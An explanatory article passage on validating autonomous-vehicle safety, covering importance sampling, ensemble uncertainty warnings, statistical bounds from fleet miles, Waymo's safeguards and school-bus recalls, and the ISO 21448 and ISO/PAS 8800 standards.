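Statisticians call this importance sampling. If a scene $x$ has probability $P(x)$ on the road and $Q(x)$ in the test, a crash in that scene gets the weight $P(x)/Q(x)$.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applied the idea to a real car. Simulated vehicles learned when to carry out a dangerous manoeuvre, and their training left out most uneventful moments, much as GIGAFLOW discards them. The real car then drove on test tracks and received data about these simulated vehicles as if they were there. The paper reports that this method evaluated the car's safety between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than tests in which dangerous manoeuvres are as frequent as in normal driving.

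The result depends on $P$, which developers estimate from ordinary driving. If cut-ins are three times as common in a new city as in that driving, the crash rate from cut-ins there is three times the estimate. If the developer's traffic model gives a danger zero probability, the calculation omits it, no matter how many kilometres are simulated.

### Disagreement between networks as a warning

Instead of predicting every unfamiliar scene, a developer can try to make the car recognise one when it arrives. Filos and colleagues trained several networks on random resamples of the same demonstrations, each from different starting values. Network $k$ gives a plan $y$ in scene $x$ the probability density $q_k(y \mid x)$, and their disagreement about the plan is

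$$u(y) = \text{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y \mid x)\big]$$

The networks should produce similar outputs in familiar scenes because the demonstrations constrain all of them. In unfamiliar scenes, their outputs depend more on chance and tend to diverge.

One version of the method scores each plan by the lowest log-density that any network gives it, then chooses the plan with the highest score. For example, if three networks give plan A log-densities of −1, −1 and −9, and all three give plan B −3, the method chooses B because its lowest value is −3 and A's is −9, even though two of the networks score A higher. On CARNOVEL's roundabouts, this version completed 42% of trips, against 20% for a similar method that uses a single network. On hills, it completed 87.5%, against 70%. The car still failed on more than half of its roundabout trips, so choosing plans cautiously only partly made up for the lack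 of training on roundabouts.

To test uncertainty as a warning, the team collected 50 scenes that led to a crash for each method and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. Disagreement between the networks was a useful warning sign, but a single network's low probability for its own plan was not. The team also had the car request a demonstration whenever disagreement exceeded a threshold. Success improved as demonstrations accumulated, although a network that keeps learning in this way can forget what it learned earlier.

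The networks are trained on the same demonstrations with the same cost function, so they can learn the same shortcut. If all of them treat a road printed on a wall as a real one, their outputs will agree on a path into the wall and the car will get no warning. A disagreement threshold low enough to catch most dangers may also cause false alarms. Even a correct warning helps only if the car has a safe response, and at 30 m/s it travels 120 m in four seconds. Guan and colleagues list planning under uncertainty and safety checks during driving among the field's open problems.

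### What 200 million miles can rule out

Driving on public roads avoids simulator error, and the number of miles limits how common an unseen event can be. If an event has a probability $p$ per mile and the miles are independent, the probability of $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

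After 200 million miles without a given event, the upper bound on its rate is one per 67 million miles. Calculating this bound requires no knowledge of the model or its training, but the bound applies only if future miles resemble past ones and the same system drives them.

New software breaks the second assumption, because an update can change how the car responds in a situation that the previous version handled well. A cautious analyst would therefore restart the count after each update. At 2 million miles a week, a version used for six weeks collects 12 million miles, which lowers the bound only to one event per 4 million miles. Miles driven with older software remain relevant if the update changed little, but no formula determines how much weight to give them.

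A new city has different roads, weather and driving habits. If 2 million of the 200 million miles were driven in that city, those miles alone support a bound of about one event per 670,000 miles there.

For rare situations, the number of encounters matters more than the number of miles. Suppose a car meets a flooded fast road once in 10 million miles, or about 20 times in 200 million. Even if it responded correctly every time, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 14% per encounter. Such encounters would still be rare, but people in the next car to reach a flooded road would have little assurance that it would respond correctly.

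### Waymo's safeguards

*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo says its safety data show that its cars already make roads safer in the cities it serves. An overall crash rate is useful evidence about common kinds of crash, but a failure in a rare kind of scene hardly changes it.

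Waymo describes several safeguards that do not depend on the planner having learned the right behaviour. It tests in closed-loop simulation, where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. A separate AI system, the Critic, searches millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles for poor driving. In the car, another AI-based system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Because these checks are separate from the planner, one mistaken objective is less likely to affect both. A fault can still get through if the checks do not detect it.

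### Stopped school buses

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, after a driverless Waymo car passed a bus whose stop arm was out. Because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, NHTSA judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December. According to its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause involved a feature that keeps the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could treat a car waiting for a bus as an obstruction and move it off while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature was older, but by Waymo's account this behaviour first appeared with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed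 how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions, and had installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

These figures illustrate how an update can undermine the $3/n$ bound. The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025. If the behaviour had never occurred in those miles, as Waymo's account implies, the bound would have been one event per 33 million miles. The new release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Over the next two months the cars drove roughly 18 million miles and received 12 citations for this behaviour, or one per 1.5 million miles. That rate is more than 20 times the earlier bound.

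The violations continued after Waymo began installing the fix. In a letter in NHTSA's files, Austin's school district counted 19 since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove on. Some of the five may have involved cars without the fix, since installation took until 17 November. Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

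At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had asked for help, as Filos and colleagues recommend for uncertain scenes, but the human's answer was wrong.

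In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix had lasted almost a year. NHTSA keeps the total count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot compare the rates. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

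The public record does not link these failures to a training objective. Waymo's explanation resembles a case of wrongly weighted objectives, since the system prioritised keeping out of the way over staying stopped. But the recall report does not mention a cost function or a reward, or specify whether this priority came from training or a written rule. It attributes the change in behaviour to a new prediction method. NHTSA is investigating what caused the incidents that occurred after the fix.

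Other recalls concern different rare scenes. According to two NHTSA notices, Waymo's software could drive into standing water on faster roads, and could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. In both cases, Waymo restricted where or in what weather the cars could drive while it developed a software remedy. Such restrictions protect passengers without requiring the model to handle the scene, provided that the company can predict where the danger will be.

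In August 2026, Waymo listed police hand signals among its examples of scenes that require the software to interpret what people intend. Three months later, the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for failing to stay stopped for such signals and for entering closed freeway lanes, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

### What two standards ask of developers

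ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers dangers that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and then argue that the remaining risk from both is acceptably low. They must also keep monitoring the vehicles in use. Since nobody can list the unknown scenarios, developers have to support their argument with evidence such as varied simulation, road miles and a declining rate of new discoveries.

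ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI system, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and support their safety case with evidence from design, training, testing and use. Neither standard prescribes a cost function or a maximum crash rate. Developers set their own acceptance criteria and have to justify them.
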